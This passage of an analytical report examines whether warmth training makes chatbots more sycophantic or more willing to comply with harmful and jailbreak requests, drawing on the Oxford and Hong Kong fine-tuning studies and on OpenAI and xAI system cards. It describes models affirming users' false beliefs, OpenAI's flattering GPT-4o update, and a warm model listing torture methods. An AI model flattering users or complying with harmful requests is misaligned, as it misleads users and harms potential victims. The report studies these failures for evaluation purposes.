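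A correlation of 0.26 means that agreeableness accounts for about 7% of the variation in how people ranked. That isn't negligible by the standards of this research, since Bègue and colleagues cite an estimate that the changes Milgram made to the situation had effects equivalent to correlations of 0.30 to 0.40. But the estimate for agreeableness is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03, which is almost nothing, to 0.47. Participants also took the personality test eight months after the experiment, and taking part might have changed how they saw themselves. Bègue and colleagues reply that such traits are fairly stable and that the delay would have weakened any effect.

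Other experiments give the idea less support. In a 2012 experiment by Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, participants could obey an unethical request, refuse it or report it, and those who obeyed did not differ from the rest on any standard personality measure. Another Milgram-style experiment, on 39 American undergraduates, found no meaningful link between agreeableness and obedience, and its more conscientious participants were more reluctant to obey. With so few people, it could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.26, so it is weak evidence against the French result. The French result is also weak evidence, because it is a single finding with a wide margin of error.

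### Don't agreeable people care about the victim?

Agreeable people tended to give stronger shocks, which may seem odd because they are also supposed to be kind and sympathetic, and so should be the first to stop when the contestant screams.

One reply is that agreeableness combines two tendencies that can conflict. DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson, in *Between Facets and Domains* (2007), analysed the answers of 481 American adults to two long personality questionnaires and found that the agreeableness scales fell into two groups. They called one compassion, meaning emotional concern for others, and the other politeness, meaning consideration and respect for what others want. Their figures show how closely each scale tracks each tendency, with 1 as the closest possible match:

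| Scale | Compassion | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Sympathy | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Cooperation | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Compliance | 0.35 | 0.71 |

In people, then, warmth is mainly associated with sympathy, and compliance with politeness. But compassion and politeness correlate at 0.54, so a warm person is more likely than average to be compliant. Text about warm people presumably reflects this.

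Politeness and compassion also predict different behaviour. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, had 340 people divide ten points between themselves and a partner. Polite people gave more away, while compassion made no difference once the researchers controlled for politeness. Half of the participants then saw somebody else divide points unfairly and could spend their own points to compensate the loser. Compassion predicted how much they spent (a correlation of 0.27), but politeness hardly did (0.11).

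In the game show, compassion for the contestant would have been a reason to stop, while politeness towards the host would have been a reason to go on. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) report in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that Milgram noticed his participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off. They also report that in versions of the experiment where people could stop without openly defying the experimenter, 11% on average went to the end, compared with 55% in versions where stopping meant a confrontation. This very large gap supports Milgram's observation, although the versions may have differed in other ways as well.

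This is a plausible explanation of the French result, but the study didn't test it. Bègue and colleagues' questionnaire gave each person a single agreeableness score, so it can't show whether the polite participants gave stronger shocks and the compassionate ones gave weaker shocks.

Evidence that compassion protects victims is mixed. Bègue and Vezirian (2024), in *Instrumental harm toward animals in a milgram-like experiment in France*, asked people to give increasing doses of a toxic chemical to a large robotic fish that they believed was alive. Most of them killed it, and those with low empathy went significantly further than the rest. Yet in *Non-significant results as for the association between heart rate variability* (2025), a preregistered study of 145 people given a similar task, empathy did not significantly predict who would take part. The researchers committed to their predictions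 in advance, so this null result deserves some weight.

Politeness may not always favour obedience either. *Personality and moral judgment* links it to deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about more good. Polite people respect norms, including those against hurting people and against making a scene. When these conflict, which one they follow may depend on which is more prominent. A polite person might refuse at once if somebody plainly proposed a crime, but find it very hard to stop halfway through a task set by a respectable host.

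### Warm people who ask and warm people who are asked

Other research looks at the warmth of the person making the request rather than the person receiving it. In *Effects of a smile on mood and helping behavior*, experimenters who either smiled or kept a neutral expression asked 480 Dutch passers-by to take part in a study. Passers-by often smiled back, and those who smiled were more willing to help. Smiling worked better for male experimenters than for female ones.

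Warm speakers aren't always more persuasive. Linne, Schäfer and Bohner (2022), in *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, showed 92 people a favourable review of a shower foam and varied which group had supposedly written it. Readers liked the foam better when the reviewers came from a group stereotyped as competent but cold, such as lawyers, than from one stereotyped as warm but less competent, such as housewives. The averages were 3.5 and 2.5 on a seven-point scale. Reviews by students, whom readers saw as warm and reasonably competent, did about as well as those by lawyers and other cold groups, so the lower ratings were probably due to the lack of competence.

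In a second experiment, the cold but competent groups were again more persuasive when the researchers had encouraged readers to be accurate, but the warm groups were more persuasive when the encouragement was to seek connection with others. The effect did not depend on how carefully people processed the arguments in either experiment.

A chatbot can be the source of advice or the recipient of a request. Linne and colleagues' results suggest that a warm chatbot might be especially persuasive to lonely users who want company, which would be a reason to worry about what it tells them. But when a user asks for a telephone script to defraud pensioners, the chatbot is the recipient, and the counterpart of the smiling experimenter is a friendly user. Research on warm sources is therefore little help in predicting whether a warm chatbot will refuse. The relevant comparison is with a warm person who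 has to answer someone else's request.

### Which human variable fits a warm persona?

Mood fits worst, because it passes and because a warm model need not be in any state resembling happiness.

Outward manner is the closest human match to a model's warmth, since that warmth lies in the impression its replies make. A person can learn to make a friendly impression without becoming more obliging. For example, a doctor's receptionist can sound sorry that no appointments are left without adding one. *Uncovering the structure of agreeableness from self-report measures* gives some support for treating manner as separate, since it divides agreeableness into five parts and distinguishes affability from both compassion and morality. None of the experiments on mood, obedience or smiling tests whether people who have learned to sound friendly grant more harmful requests.

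Agreeableness is the better comparison if warmth training changes more than the model's manner. It might, because replies that validate a user's feelings are also examples of avoiding conflict. Cheung and Yang take this view, so their remedy uses dialogue from speakers low in agreeableness. Even then, a model might learn mainly the compassionate half of the trait or mainly the polite half, and the consequences would differ.

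| If a warm persona works like | Plain harmful request | Disguised harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| A good mood | No more compliance, perhaps less | More compliance, if the disguise hides the victim |
| Politeness | More compliance, especially if the user insists | More compliance, if refusing would seem rude or suspicious |
| Compassion | Less compliance, if the victim is obvious | More compliance, if the user seems to be the one in need |
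| Outward manner only | No change, except in the wording of refusals | No change |

These predictions extrapolate from small experiments on people, and those for disguised requests are more speculative. Of the four, only politeness clearly predicts more compliance with plain harmful requests, mainly when refusing means a confrontation. Most refusal benchmarks send a single message and record the answer, so a model that had become polite in this sense might pass them and still give in when a user objected to its refusal and asked again.

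## Warmth training and agreement with false beliefs

The human evidence gives only loose guidance about warm chatbots, because nobody knows in advance which human trait a warm persona resembles. A more direct approach is to train models to be warm and see what changes, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with five models in the Oxford experiment, which *Nature* published in April 2026. The warm models made considerably more factual errors than their originals. They were also more sycophantic, but by less than the publicity suggested.

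### Making five models warmer

The researchers started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT. They removed unsuitable material, sorted the rest by type (refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and everything else) and sampled equally from each type. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They included refusals because a model trained without them might lose its tendency to refuse.

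OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style, and the researchers checked 50 random rewrites against the originals. They fine-tuned Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o itself on the rewritten conversations. All five models date from 2024 and range in size from 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to perhaps trillions.

To check that the training worked, the researchers used a score called SocioT Warmth. It relies on GPT-2, a small and much older language model, to estimate how likely a reply would be if a friend, lover, mentor or idol had said it, and how likely if a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator had:

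warmth = log P(reply | close speaker) − log P(reply | distant speaker)

A high score means the reply reads as if it comes from a close relationship. That isn't quite the same as friendly intent, so the researchers also asked people to rate the replies, and the raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

Each model went through the training conversations ten times (ten epochs). Warmth rose steeply during the first two epochs and then levelled off. The researchers ran their main tests on the copies saved after epoch 2, to avoid the damage that excessive fine-tuning can do.

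### Asking each question 18 ways

The test questions all had known answers and came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions), and Disinfo (conspiracy theories). The researchers used all 125 Disinfo questions and 500 from each of the other sets. They reworded the medical questions to sound like ones a user might type, so that an exam-style patient became "my brother, a 15-year-old".

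The researchers asked the models each question in nine contexts. In one, the question stood alone. In each of the others, the user also expressed happiness, sadness or anger, claimed a close bond with the model, looked up to it, treated it as a subordinate, or described the stakes as high or low. In every context, the user gave either no opinion or a false one, which makes 18 conditions. The user gave a false opinion by naming a wrong answer or doubting the right one. The researchers analysed 439,792 answers in total.

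GPT-4o marked an answer as correct if any part of it agreed with the right answer, so models were not penalized for surrounding a fact with sympathy. Two of the researchers also marked a sample of 235 answers. They agreed with each other on 95.7%, and GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%. This agreement is respectable, but GPT-4o's mistakes could distort a difference of a few points if they fell mostly on warm replies.

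### How much accuracy the models lost

Warmth fine-tuning raised the error rate on plain questions by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set, and the average relative increase was about 60%.

The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) describes a warm model that was asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. It replied that there were "lots of differing opinions", while the original model said yes. The user had expressed no doubts about the landings, so the reply was a factual error and not sycophancy. In Ibrahim and colleagues' online summary, a warm model treats coughing as a helpful response to a heart attack, a well-known hoax.

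The abstract of the *Nature* paper reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, although the average increase was 7.43 points. The figures differ because the average combines widely varying results. In the earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim and colleagues list the change for each model in each of the 18 conditions. The increases range from 0.25 points, for Llama-8B on plain questions, to 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B when a sad user stated a false belief. In that condition, the warm Qwen-32B got about half of the questions wrong.

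Only about a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition show an increase of 10 points or more, and nearly all of those come from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. GPT-4o's increases were roughly 2 to 8 points. The headline range therefore describes the worse results, and the average is a better guide to what to expect on an ordinary question.

The press release adds to the confusion by reporting "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". For a model that gets 20% of answers wrong, 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes would mean an error rate of 22% to 26%, while an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points would mean 30% to 50%. The average relative increase in errors was larger than the press release suggests.

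One scoring decision could have inflated the increase. The researchers used keywords to detect replies in which a model declined to answer, and they excluded those replies except on Disinfo, where declining counted as correct. The original Llama-70B declined 633 of its 14,000 medical questions, while the warm version declined only 50. If the additional questions the warm version answered were hard, they could have raised its medical error rate, but only by about four points even if it got all of them wrong. Llama-8B shows a similar pattern, but the other models do not, and two of them had the largest losses of accuracy.

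### Separating agreement from error

When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The warm models also made more errors when users stated no belief, so the 11-point gap is not all due to increased sycophancy.

To account for errors a model would make anyway, the researchers' measure of sycophancy subtracts each model's error rate without the false belief from its error rate with it. For example, the original Qwen-32B got 17.3% of plain questions wrong and 21.1% wrong when the user added a false belief, an increase of 3.8 percentage points. The warm version went from 27.0% to 34.3%, an increase of 7.3 points. With the false belief present, the warm version's error rate was 13.2 points higher than the original's, but 9.7 points of that gap already existed on plain questions. Warmth had increased sycophancy by the remaining 3.5 points.

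The researchers let the models vary their wording at random, so an answer could change between the two versions of a question by chance. These changes go in both directions, so they should largely cancel out over thousands of answers.

The same subtraction, applied to the figures in the earlier version of the paper, gives these results for all five models. The questions here had no emotional or other context.

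| Model | Errors, original | Errors, warm | Sycophancy, original | Sycophancy, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 12.2% | 2.4 points | 5.1 points |
| Llama-8B | 29.3% | 29.5% | 4.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Llama-70B | 21.5% | 26.3% | 6.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0% | 32.1% | 7.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen-32B | 17.3% | 27.0% | 3.8 points | 7.3 points |

Changes in sycophancy did not track changes in accuracy. After warmth training, Llama-8B answered plain questions about as accurately as before but became more than twice as sycophantic, while Mistral-Small became much less accurate but no more sycophantic. Mistral-Small abandoned about the same share of its correct answers as before, so having fewer of them does not explain why its sycophancy did not rise.

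Differences of a point or two in the table may be chance. Averaged over all nine contexts, sycophancy rose in every model, by 1.3 points in Llama-70B to 6.4 in Qwen-32B. In the researchers' own statistical analysis of all the answers, warmth fine-tuning raised error rates by 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 points with one, so it increased sycophancy by about 3.4 points on average.

The researchers also report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. They seem to be comparing total error rates. When a false belief was present, the original models got roughly 24% of answers wrong on average and the warm ones roughly 35%, a relative increase of a little over 40%. Those totals include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so the figure partly reflects the loss of accuracy. This distinction may not matter much to users, since the chatbot fails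 to correct them either way, but it matters a good deal for explaining why warmth has this effect.

### Sad users and happy ones

When the user expressed sadness, the warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals, compared with 7.43 points more on plain questions. Happiness and anger had no significant effect. When the user looked up to the model, the difference shrank to 5.2 points.

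The 11.9 points come from questions in which the user had stated no belief, so a reluctance to contradict sad users doesn't explain them. A wrong answer to a factual question wouldn't comfort the user either. Perhaps messages about personal troubles push a warm model further into the style of a supportive friend and it attends less to the question, but the experiment didn't test this.

The effect also varied between models:

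| Model | Extra errors, plain question | Extra errors, sad user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 points | 13.0 points |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 points | 11.5 points |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 points | 20.8 points |

When the user was sad, three of the five warmth-tuned models did much worse and the other two did, if anything, slightly better. Sadness barely affected the original models. The original Qwen-32B, for example, lost only about one point of accuracy. So a sad message can expose a weakness created by warmth fine-tuning, but not in every model, and the average of 11.9 points hides this variation.

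### Ruling out other causes

The researchers ran several checks to find out whether warmth itself was responsible, starting with whether the warm models had simply lost ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except Llama-8B, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. The warm models also refused plainly harmful requests about as often as before.

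These results suggest that most of the models still had the knowledge they needed but used it less reliably in conversation. A developer who ran only the standard tests would probably have missed the problem.

Reply length explains little of the increase in errors. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the original models' 877, and a shorter reply has fewer chances to include the right answer. But each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate only 0.32 points lower, so the difference in length accounts for less than half a point. After adjusting for length, the increase was still 6.99 points.

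The most important check was fine-tuning Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o to be cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

This control is stronger because, according to the earlier version of the paper, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If GPT-4o had introduced factual mistakes when it made the replies warmer, many of them would have carried over into the cold replies, and the cold models should have become less accurate too.

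However, cold training itself raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78.3% to 85.4%, so the warm version was nearly 12 points worse than the cold one but only about 5 points worse than the original. Concise, direct replies may themselves improve accuracy, so the comparison with cold models could exaggerate the harm that warmth does. The researchers accept that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. A third version trained on the replies before they were rewritten would have been a useful comparison.

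The researchers also tried making the same three models warm with a system prompt instead of training. They describe the effects as similar but weaker and less consistent. That description fits the accuracy results, though it may overstate the effect on Llama-70B, since the warm prompt raised that model's accuracy in 15 of the 18 conditions.

Asking for warmth in the prompt reduced accuracy less than training for it did, but it increased sycophancy about as much or more in Llama-70B and Qwen-32B. With the warm prompt, Llama-70B got more plain questions right than before, but a false belief lowered its accuracy by 10.4 points instead of 6.4. Averaged over all nine contexts, the prompt increased Llama-70B's sycophancy by 2.7 points, compared with 1.3 for fine-tuning. For Qwen-32B, the increases were almost identical, at 6.3 and 6.4 points.

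This result is some of the best evidence in the experiment that warmth and agreement are linked. Damage from fine-tuning cannot explain it, because a prompt involves no training. But the prompt included an instruction to validate users' feelings, which comes close to an instruction to agree, so the result may reflect this way of prompting for warmth more than warmth in general.

### How far the results extend

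Ibrahim and colleagues point out that their experiment could understate or overstate the problem. They trained the models on ordinary conversations, whereas a companion app might use much more intimate ones. They also tested questions with definite answers, and a warm model may more readily tell people what they want to hear about a relationship than about a fact such as a country's capital. They report early evidence that the warm models affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice.

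Large developers, however, use more elaborate training than the researchers did, and their methods may balance warmth with accuracy better. Users may also rarely combine a personal disclosure, a strong emotion and a factual question in one message. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warmer would have the same effect.

Another limitation is that the models are old. Developers have since released several generations of stronger ones, and GPT-4o, the only commercial model tested, lost less accuracy than most of the others. No independent replication or detailed critique seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Five models from four developers are a fairly broad sample, but one team chose all the training examples, prompts and scoring rules.

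### What happened when companies released warmer chatbots

Companies have also changed the manner of widely used chatbots, and some have published what they found. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users soon found that the new version flattered them and agreed too readily. By 27 April, OpenAI had changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

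OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had adjusted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. A few days later, it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have made the model sycophantic.

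The user feedback probably mattered most. During part of its training, a model learns to produce replies that earn a high score, and OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to that score. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the influence of the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before launch, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that models had to pass before release. The company launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

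Ibrahim and colleagues cite the episode as a sign that the conflict they found already affects real products, but it resembles their experiment less than that implies. OpenAI rewarded the model for replies that users approved of, which can teach agreement directly, and the friendlier manner may have come from the same reward. The models in the Oxford experiment learned only from rewritten replies, with no reward for approval. GPT-4o's problems also went beyond agreement about facts, since OpenAI describes the model as fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Neither account gives a sycophancy rate from before or after the update, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared.

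OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 after users complained that it was too formal. In the announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". This is the closest thing to a commercial counterexample to the Oxford result, but the announcement did not include the figures or describe the tests.

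Three months later the company released GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes as "warmer, more intelligent" and better at following instructions. OpenAI's system card, or safety report, compares the model with the 15 August and 3 October versions of its predecessor (*GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, 2025). The table shows the percentage of replies that OpenAI's graders did not judge unsafe, in conversations the company chose for their difficulty.

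| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 70.0 | 80.7 | 85.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 78.3 | 86.2 | 91.8 |
| Harassment | 68.3 | 74.5 | 83.6 |
| Sexual content | 78.2 | 95.1 | 91.7 |
| Mental health | 25.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8 | 98.6 | 94.5 |
| Jailbreaks | 68.3 | 85.0 | 97.6 |

The warmer model did better than the October version on wrongdoing and harassment, and much better on jailbreaks, where unsafe replies fell from 15% to 2.4%. It did slightly worse on sexual content, on users who showed signs of mania or delusion, and on emotional reliance, which means encouraging an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The decline on emotional reliance was small, even though that is where one might most expect a warmer manner to cause trouble. The card has no score for sycophancy, so its results neither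 support nor contradict the main Oxford finding.

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to make the October version better at recognising distress and responding with care. It gave fewer unsafe replies than the August version in 12 of 13 categories and better resisted all four kinds of jailbreak that OpenAI tested. A more caring model can evidently also be safer when the developer trains for both. The October version's accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%, a change in the same direction as the Oxford result but too small to support a conclusion.

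The August version's scores differ between the two cards. On emotional reliance, for instance, it scores 50.7% in one and 68.8% in the other. OpenAI had warned that its newer tests might change, so comparing models within a card is safer than comparing them across cards.

Grok 4.1, which xAI released in November 2025, is the commercial release that most resembles the Oxford result. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the model came top in a test of emotional intelligence and replied with much more empathy than its predecessors to a user who missed their cat. But in xAI's own tests, its sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for the previous model to 0.19 for the version that reasons before it answers. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* gives the same figures, and 0.23 for the version that doesn't. The Decoder also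 reports a smaller rise in deception, from 0.43 to 0.49 for the reasoning version and 0.46 for the other.

The Decoder adds that xAI reported improvements in blocking harmful use. So the more empathetic Grok agreed with users' mistakes more often but did not become easier to misuse. This may be partly because xAI trained directly for refusal. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) says the company trained the model on examples of good responses to both harmless and harmful requests, and added filters that block requests about subjects such as biological weapons.

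Later model cards from the company also treat these failures separately. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. The card's jailbreak test counts cases where the model answers a disguised request it would otherwise have refused. The Oxford measure of sycophancy follows the same logic. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has separate sections on refusals, jailbreaks and sycophancy.

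### Why a new release cannot isolate warmth

A new release usually changes many things at once, so we can't safely conclude from GPT-5.1 that warmth is harmless, or from Grok 4.1 that it causes sycophancy. If a warmer manner raised the share of unsafe replies by 5 percentage points while better safety training lowered it by 15, the published scores would show a 10-point improvement but not the increase caused by warmth.

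GPT-5.1 Instant became warmer, but it also gained the ability to decide when to reason before it replies. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, had already scored 97.4% on the same jailbreak test, almost the same as GPT-5.1 Instant. The new ability may therefore explain most of GPT-5.1 Instant's improvement. Grok 4.1's sycophancy could come from its greater empathy or from any other difference in how xAI trained it.

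Companies also choose which models to release. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained that the safety tests a model had to pass before launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and that none measured sycophancy. If warmth training had made a model more willing to help criminals, those tests might well have caught it and the company could have fixed the model before release, but a more sycophantic model could have passed. Public releases could therefore show steady refusals and rising sycophancy even if warmth training weakened resistance to harmful requests and to false beliefs equally during development.

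OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release checks, which should make its newer models less sycophantic but will also make any underlying effect of warmth harder for outsiders to see. To measure that effect, a company would have to compare two copies of a model that differ only in manner, as the Oxford researchers did. The GPT-5 change of August 2025 may have come close, since OpenAI described it as a subtle adjustment to the model's personality. The scores from before and after that change would be worth publishing.

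## Warmth training and refusal of harmful requests

Two teams have compared warmth-trained models with their originals to test whether the training makes them more willing to help with harmful requests, and their conclusions conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Cheung and Yang, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, concluded in June 2026 that warmth fine-tuning makes models more susceptible to jailbreaks and more likely to produce harmful output.

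Cheung and Yang's figures are much less clear than their conclusion. They made 16 comparisons between an original model and a copy trained on replies rewritten for warmth. The measured rate of unsafe answers rose in seven, fell in eight and stayed the same in one.

### The Oxford test

The Oxford researchers put the AdvBench requests to all five original models and all five warm ones, and GPT-4o judged the replies. In the earlier version of their paper, Ibrahim and colleagues give the percentage of requests that each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals:

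| Model | Original | Warm | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 (97.7–99.6) | 98.5 (97.3–99.4) | −0.2 |
| Llama-8B | 97.9 (96.7–99.0) | 98.3 (97.1–99.2) | +0.4 |
| Llama-70B | 95.4 (93.6–97.1) | 93.5 (91.3–95.6) | −1.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 51.5 (47.3–56.2) | 52.1 (47.7–56.4) | +0.6 |
| Qwen-32B | 99.0 (98.1–99.8) | 98.7 (97.5–99.4) | −0.3 |

Chance could easily produce any of these changes. Even the largest, in Llama-70B, amounts to about ten extra unsafe answers out of 520.

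AdvBench requests are so blunt that four of the original models refused nearly all of them, and a slightly weakened model might still do so. Mistral-Small is more informative because it originally refused only about half, and warmth training barely changed that rate. Its accuracy on plain factual questions fell by 15 points, more than any other model's. Warmth training can evidently do a lot of damage to a model's answers without much change in how often it refuses. However, the intervals for Mistral-Small are wide, and the test could have missed a change of about five points.

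Ibrahim and colleagues describe no disguise or attack text added to the AdvBench requests, although they call AdvBench an "adversarial-attacks benchmark" in their *Nature* paper. The test therefore measured compliance with harmful requests, and its reassuring result doesn't extend to jailbreaks.

The result also depends on the training data. Refusals made up a sixth of the Oxford conversations, or about 270, so the training taught the warm models to decline in a friendly way.

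The number of safety refusals may have been much smaller. Ibrahim and colleagues identified refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I apologize", "Unfortunately" and "unable to". That search also matches replies in which a chatbot apologises for a mistake or explains that it can't open a web page. Still, the training data in the Oxford experiment included at least some refusals, so a developer who trained a companion chatbot only on affectionate conversation might get a different result.

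### The Hong Kong experiments

Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four smaller models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: SmolLM3, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. Their most direct test of warmth followed the Oxford procedure. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 3,231 exchanges from ShareGPT, the same public collection the Oxford study used, with the Oxford instructions.

The second experiment used 1,431 training examples from EmpatheticDialogues, in which people respond to each other's accounts of emotional experiences. The third used 1,000 mental health conversations, again with replies rewritten for warmth. Each experiment also included a version designed to preserve the model's refusals.

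The plain safety test consists of direct harmful requests, 30 in each of ten categories such as fraud, hate speech and cybercrime. The mixed safety test combines direct harmful requests with attack-style prompts.

The table shows the percentage of answers they counted as unsafe before and after warmth training on the ShareGPT replies.

| Model | Plain test, original | Plain test, warm | Mixed test, original | Mixed test, warm |
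|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 38.00 | 51.67 | 67.17 | 76.60 |
| Qwen | 40.33 | 49.00 | 78.49 | 32.08 |
| Llama | 95.67 | 56.33 | 87.92 | 82.26 |
| Mistral | 60.67 | 36.00 | 78.11 | 78.11 |

On the plain test, two models became less safe and two became safer. The average fell from 58.7% to 48.3%, mainly because of Llama. Without Llama, it barely changed, from 46.3% to 45.6%. On the mixed test, only SmolLM3 became less safe.

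Cheung and Yang acknowledge this pattern in their results section, but in their abstract they state without qualification that warmth fine-tuning weakens safety. Their significance tests don't address that claim, because they compare the warm models with the safer versions and not with the originals. Applying the same kind of test to the warm models and the originals shows that SmolLM3's rise on the plain test is clearly more than chance. Qwen's rise is borderline (p ≈ 0.03) and would miss the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that Cheung and Yang set.

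The other two experiments make the overall result even less clear. This table shows the change from the original model in percentage points, with a plus sign meaning more unsafe answers.

| Training data | Test | SmolLM3 | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm ShareGPT | Plain | +13.7 | +8.7 | −39.3 | −24.7 |
| Warm ShareGPT | Mixed | +9.4 | −46.4 | −5.7 | 0.0 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | Plain | +22.3 | +35.0 | −4.7 | +28.7 |
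| EmpatheticDialogues | Mixed | +12.1 | +4.5 | 0.0 | +16.2 |
| Warm mental health | Plain | −14.3 | +23.0 | −34.7 | +1.7 |
| Warm mental health | Mixed | −5.3 | +7.9 | −4.5 | +9.1 |

EmpatheticDialogues did by far the most consistent damage. But it is also the least controlled test of warmth, because the models learned from ordinary people chatting, who differ from a chatbot in many ways besides being warm, rather than from chatbot replies with only the tone changed. ESConv, another collection of emotional-support conversations, raised the unsafe rate on the plain test by 15.3 points in Qwen and 4.3 in SmolLM3 but lowered it by 15.3 in Mistral and 9.7 in Llama.

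SmolLM3 became less safe after training on warm ShareGPT replies but safer after training on warm mental health replies. Mistral became much safer on the plain test after the ShareGPT training and hardly changed after the mental health training. These results should have been more alike if warmth itself reliably weakened refusal.

Other kinds of fine-tuning have also had opposite effects on the safety of different models. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that adding role-play instructions to the training data made Llama-3 less safe but in some cases made Mistral and Qwen2 safer.

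### A model that hardly refused to begin with

Llama did not become less safe in any of the six comparisons, probably because it had little room to get worse. Before any warmth training, it gave answers that counted as unsafe to about 95% of the plain requests. By contrast, the Llama-8B that the Oxford researchers tested refused 98% of AdvBench requests.

The two teams seem to have used different versions of Llama. Ibrahim and colleagues used the Instruct version, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Cheung and Yang include "Instruct" in the names of their Qwen and Mistral models but not their Llama model, which they describe as having had minimal safety training. They probably started from the base model, which had been trained only to continue text.

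Testing a model that never learned to refuse cannot show whether warmth training erodes refusal. Training on a chatbot's replies may just have taught this Llama model to act more like a chatbot, and so to refuse some requests.

Leaving Llama out makes the results more favourable to Cheung and Yang's claim. Of the 18 remaining comparisons in the table, the unsafe rate rose in 13, fell in four and stayed the same in one. But six of the 13 rises come from EmpatheticDialogues. In the 12 comparisons that used replies GPT-4o had rewritten to be warm, the rate rose in seven and fell in four.

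### Counting refusals by their wording

Cheung and Yang scored the plain test by keyword matching, with a list of about 30 phrases, and the mixed test with similar rules. A warm refusal that avoids those phrases therefore counts as compliance, which could produce a false rise in the unsafe rate. The original SmolLM3 refused 62% of the plain requests by this measure. If the warm version refused the same requests but worded 22% of those refusals without any listed phrase, such as "Let's find a way through this that doesn't hurt anybody", its unsafe rate would appear to rise by 13.6 points, almost exactly the rise that Cheung and Yang found. For Qwen, new wording in about 15% of refusals would be enough.

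EmpatheticDialogues may distort the score even more. A model that has learned to chat sympathetically might answer a request for a phishing email with "Oh no, what happened?" The method would count that reply as unsafe because it contains no stock refusal, even though it gives no help with phishing.

The method can also miss harmful answers, since it counts a sympathetic "I'm sorry" as a refusal even if harmful help follows. But for this to explain all of Mistral's fall from 60.7% to 36.0%, about two in five of its harmful answers would have had to contain a listed phrase. That seems like a lot, so some of the improvement is probably real.

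Some of the harm is real too. In one example from Cheung and Yang, a user asks how to torture someone, and the warm model names several methods while promising to be there "every step of the way". It is impossible to tell from the published rates how many of the counted failures look like this one.

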